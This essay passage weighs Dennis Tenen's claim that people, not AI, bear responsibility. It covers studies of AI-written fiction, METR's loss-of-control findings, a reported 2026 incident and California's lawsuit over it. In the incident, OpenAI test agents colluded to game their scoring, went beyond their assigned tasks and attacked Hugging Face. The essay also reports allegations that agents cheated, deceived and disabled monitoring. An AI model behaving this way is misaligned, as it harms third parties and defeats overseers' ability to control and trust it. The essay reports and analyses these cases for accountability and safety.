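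The researchers report the results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI passage about 74 percent of the time, since (0.74 ÷ 0.26) ÷ (0.26 ÷ 0.74) is about 8. It does not mean that they chose it eight times as often as the human passage. The percentages below for fine-tuned AI are the researchers' own estimates, and those for prompted AI come from the same arithmetic.

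| Judges and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: chosen | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| MFA writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Trained writers easily beat a model that was only prompted, but lost to one fine-tuned on the author's books. General readers preferred the AI's prose in both cases, although they agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, not including the work of turning the raw text into a publishable novel. The MFA writers would earn $25,000 for a manuscript of that length.

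The experiment has limits that matter for Tenen. A 450-word passage is too short to show whether a plot holds together. The human writers were also imitating another author from an outline they had been given, so nobody compared an AI passage with Han Kang's own best page. But the models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better from a prompt alone. The result is also a clear example of the hidden labour he describes, since the model improved by drawing on the life's work of one living author, whom nobody had to pay beyond the price of the books.

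Tenen could reply that his point depends on the audience knowing who did the work, as football fans know that the players are human, and that a blind test removes this knowledge. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants and found that people consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped to write it. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* puts the average penalty at 6.2 percent. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty among 254 people who read very short stories. The two results are compatible, because participants in the smaller study rated stories with a human byline 4.72 out of 7 on average and those with an AI byline 4.52, a gap of about 4 percent, which is too small for a study of that size to confirm.

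Todasco and Cesare also found some support for the football comparison, since readers seemed to care how much effort went into a story. Readers guessed that a story had taken about 148 minutes to write if they thought a person had written it, and 6 minutes if they thought an AI had. Those who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more.

Readers may not care enough about human writing to pay for it. In an experiment by Martin Abel of Bowdoin College, 654 people read part of a short story labeled as written by either a human or AI. They rated the story lower when it was labeled as AI, yet they spent as long reading it and would give as much money or do as much work to finish it. This was true even of the 36 percent who said they valued human writing more.

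Outside experiments, readers seldom get a label showing whether a text contains AI writing, and none of the novels in the sales study had one. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 Amazon reviews of one to three stars and found that reviewers complained of AI authorship in 4.4 percent of them, and in 35.1 percent of those for books about generative AI. One book averaged 4.1 stars even though half of its critical reviews included this complaint.

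Kevin Duffy of Bluemoose Books, a small British literary publisher, told the Cambridge researchers that he would stamp his covers as AI-free and let the public decide. Readers who care whether a human wrote a book, as Tenen's football fans care who is playing, would then be able to tell. The novelist Tracy Chevalier, responding to the same research, expected price to matter more. She thought readers would probably buy cheap AI novels as they buy machine-made jumpers, while human novels would be expensive, like hand-knitted ones. In that case, Tenen would be right that people still value human work, but few could afford to buy it, so Szalai would also be right about the shrinking sliver of writers.

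## Whether AI is dangerous in itself

Tenen told the Harvard Gazette that "technology will neither save us nor destroy us". He thought people should know the history of AI because it would make them less anxious. He said new technology has always made people uneasy. Early experiments in talking with machines were often close to mysticism and religion, and to him today's worries still sound like "some kind of theological metaphysical problem". He had already told Publishers Weekly that AI is "not God with long hair" but a set of technologies that teams of people built. By 2025 he sounded more impatient, telling Gurung that he was frustrated with "people assigning AI agency", or treating AI as the one who acts and can take the blame. He called AI the result of collective human labour "rather than an existential threat".

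The contrast in that last remark doesn't hold, because something can be both, as with the first atomic bomb, which thousands of people worked together to build. His point about religion may explain why people feared thinking machines before they had any reason to, but it can't settle whether they have a reason now.

Editors and producers were more reassuring than Tenen was. Columbia News told its readers not to worry, but Tenen answered Glasberg "Not really and all the time" and added that technology "constantly poses challenges to our well-being". Even then, he was answering an easier question than the one about AI, since hardly anyone expects technology in general to take over the world. The Harvard Gazette's headline, about learning to stop worrying and love AI, borrows from *Dr. Strangelove*, a film comedy that ends in nuclear war, and Tenen never professes any love for AI in the interview.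 KERA promised listeners only reasons not to be afraid for their jobs.

In their notes to The Point Blank Show, the producers write that AI is neither Jesus nor the Terminator "as long as" its makers and users behave responsibly. If that is Tenen's view, then AI is dangerous whenever they behave irresponsibly.

### The car and the jet engine

His own example of a dangerous machine is a self-driving car that kills someone. "We need to say it's not the car that did that," he told the Harvard Gazette, so that people can work out whether the driver, the engineer or the company was negligent, or whether the road was at fault. He makes the same complaint about the phone that completes messages, but the stakes are higher here. An engineer loses very little by getting no credit for autocompletion, while a company that can blame its car for a death may escape liability.

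Tenen concedes more danger in his book than in the interviews. Szalai quotes him as writing that "individual AIs do pose real danger" because they can "aggregate power in the pursuit of a goal". But Tenen puts most of the blame on "our inability to hold technology makers responsible". He writes that "Don't do that" would be the obvious answer to somebody who wanted to strap a jet engine to a car and try it out in a crowded city.

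California recently handled real driverless cars much as Tenen recommends. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) describes how the state's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo's cars off the freeways in November after a series of traffic violations. In one video, a car tries to get around highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic. Waymo then took its cars off highways in its other markets too. The regulator dealt with the company and didn't have to decide whether the car meant to overtake the police. Waymo had good reason to cooperate because it hopes to expand to London and Japan and needs a reputation for safety. Lansing doubts that this will work as easily for AI that exists only as software, because software crosses borders and no equivalent department licenses it.

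The jet engine example has a more basic limitation, which is that anyone who straps one to a car knows roughly what will happen. Another machine in the book, the automatic gearbox, is just as predictable. Tenen calls it artificially intelligent because it took over decisions such as when to change down on a hill, but engineers had settled in advance how it would make each one. If every AI system were like that, tracing its behaviour back to its designers would explain nearly everything it did.

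### Acts that nobody chose

Many AI researchers worry about systems that are less like gearboxes. They use the term "loss of control" for the risk that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend and be hard for their makers to stop. The argument for taking this risk seriously applies mainly to AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It doesn't require a machine to be conscious or to hate people.

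Engineers train an agent by rewarding results rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and an agent can often get the same result in several ways. If the reward is for passing a test, training strengthens whatever leads to a pass, including fooling the program that marks the test. A more capable agent will find more of these shortcuts, including some that nobody thought to forbid. It may also learn to hide them, because it gets no reward when engineers catch it cheating. More computers, more money and help from other agents are useful for almost any task, so an agent could start acquiring them even though nobody built it to seek power. If it became good enough at this, people might not notice in time or might be unable to stop it. Tenen's phrase about aggregating power in the pursuit of a goal fairly describes that last stage.

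For its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for early signs of this at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without the company's permission. They did not have the means to keep such a deployment going against people actively trying to shut it down.

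Tenen and people who worry about loss of control could both support strict rules for AI companies. They disagree about whether a system can do something that no responsible person chose. If it can, they also have to ask whether knowing whom to blame would be enough to prevent it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone on a practice target. The test's designers had unintentionally made many of the targets impossible to break into in the required way. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED said the models were told to hack, but "not told to leave the building".

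Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices piecing together what happened next (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Most of them were looking for a way to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't do. On 11 July some of them began attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and about 700 took part. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help, according to KQED, and OpenAI realised only some days later that its own test was the source.

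Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to talk to one another, let alone to attack another company. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks, but joined anyway. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that investigators picked at random had at some point taken on work that traced back to it. Others risked their own scores by running experiments to gather information for the group. Together they reached results that none could have reached alone. This is collective intelligence in something like Tenen's sense, although the members were programs.

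"The agents attacked Hugging Face" has the form Tenen objects to. Rewritten his way, with people as the subjects, it becomes "OpenAI's staff ran tens of thousands of hacking agents at once, gave many of them impossible tasks, failed to keep them apart and took days to realise what they had done." That sentence is accurate, and a judge or a safety engineer would learn more from it than from the original. But although it includes everyone responsible, it leaves out the choice of Hugging Face as a target, because no person made that choice. Tenen's phone example doesn't have this gap, since a sentence about the engineers who wrote the phone's software covers everything the phone does.

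Tenen could object that the investigators themselves rely on metaphor, since they write about what the agents believed and what motivated them. He is right that this language can mislead, but it also led the investigators to a useful finding. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had followed OpenAI's early account and described the break-in as an attempt to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents already had a way to produce passing answers, but believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not built any such check. An engineer who wants to prevent the next attack needs to know why the agents broke in, and a list of the people responsible would not have revealed that.

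The 700 agents are more than half of the 1,200 that found the others, but there were tens of thousands of agents in all. Many of the 1,200 were also stuck on impossible tasks, so the proportion can't show how often an agent would behave this way in ordinary work. OpenAI had the right to remove confidential material from the findings, although the investigators state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. They also had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, and they describe those tools as often unreliable.

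Even so, the break-in is strong evidence that agents can do serious things nobody chose, but much weaker evidence that people can't stop them. The agents were pursuing a test score, Hugging Face shut them out, and their activity tapered off once many of the test runs had ended. This fits what METR had concluded a few months earlier.

### The case against the maker

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" and blames the company for running dangerous models in a flawed testing environment. He accuses it of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and seeks civil penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also wants a judge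 to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices, and take away any profits from the risky ones.

Bonta's language is very close to Tenen's. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." He summed up the law as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place," which is Tenen's answer to the jet engine with an exception for people who take precautions. Lansing adds that the state's complaint treats the "rogue" agent as a self-serving science-fiction story that lets OpenAI disclaim responsibility.

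Yet the state's lawyers also need to show that the agents are hard to control. In a passage Lansing quotes, they write that OpenAI admitted it "has lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". Bonta alleges that the company's models ignore instructions, cheat and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. Without claims like these, he would struggle to show that OpenAI was testing a dangerous product. METR's assessment may help him, because OpenAI took part in it months before the break-in and so almost certainly knew of the risk.

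The two halves of the state's case are compatible. If a dog bites a neighbour, the law can make the owner pay even though it was the dog that bit. The owner chose to leave the gate open, though not the bite. Similarly, OpenAI's staff chose to run the test and how closely to watch it, even though they didn't choose the attack on Hugging Face. So Tenen is right that the makers should answer for what their systems do, and he can say this without denying that the systems did it.

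Holding makers responsible can certainly help prevent such incidents, though it is harder to say whether it would prevent them. Suppose that a safeguard costs $3 million, and that going without it carries a one in ten chance of a break-in costing other people $50 million (the figures are invented). A company that never pays for the damage saves $3 million by going without the safeguard, while one that expects to pay faces an average loss of $5 million and so buys it. Bonta's office has this problem in mind when it argues, in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

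The calculation assumes that somebody knows which safeguard would work, and that may become less certain as agents improve. According to Boone, Bonta cites in his complaint OpenAI's finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, and its report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. The calculation also fails if the damage is more than the company could ever pay. Courts are also slow, and California sued four months after the break-in. That is quick for a lawsuit and soon enough when the victim has already stopped the attack, but it would not help against irreversible harm.

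OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He also listed steps OpenAI had taken since July, including strengthening safeguards and publishing independent reports. The first point is a poor defence, because OpenAI's systems are no safer if other labs have the same problem. It is more useful for understanding the cause. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described similar incidents and that METR has documented dozens more across the major companies. If they all have the problem, it probably comes partly from how companies now train agents, and penalties for OpenAI alone won't fix it.

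METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, to find out how an agent's "motives" arose from its training and the conditions in which it ran. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* went further and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an American plane crash. Such an inquiry would resemble the one Tenen proposes for the self-driving car, but the investigators would have to examine the agent as well as the driver, the engineer, the company and the road. Tenen's wording allows for this, since he told the Harvard Gazette that people must sort out the human problems "before we start blaming or praising technology". Another LessWrong commenter already wants to praise an agent that refused to join the attack,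 and asked for its name so that people can honour it.
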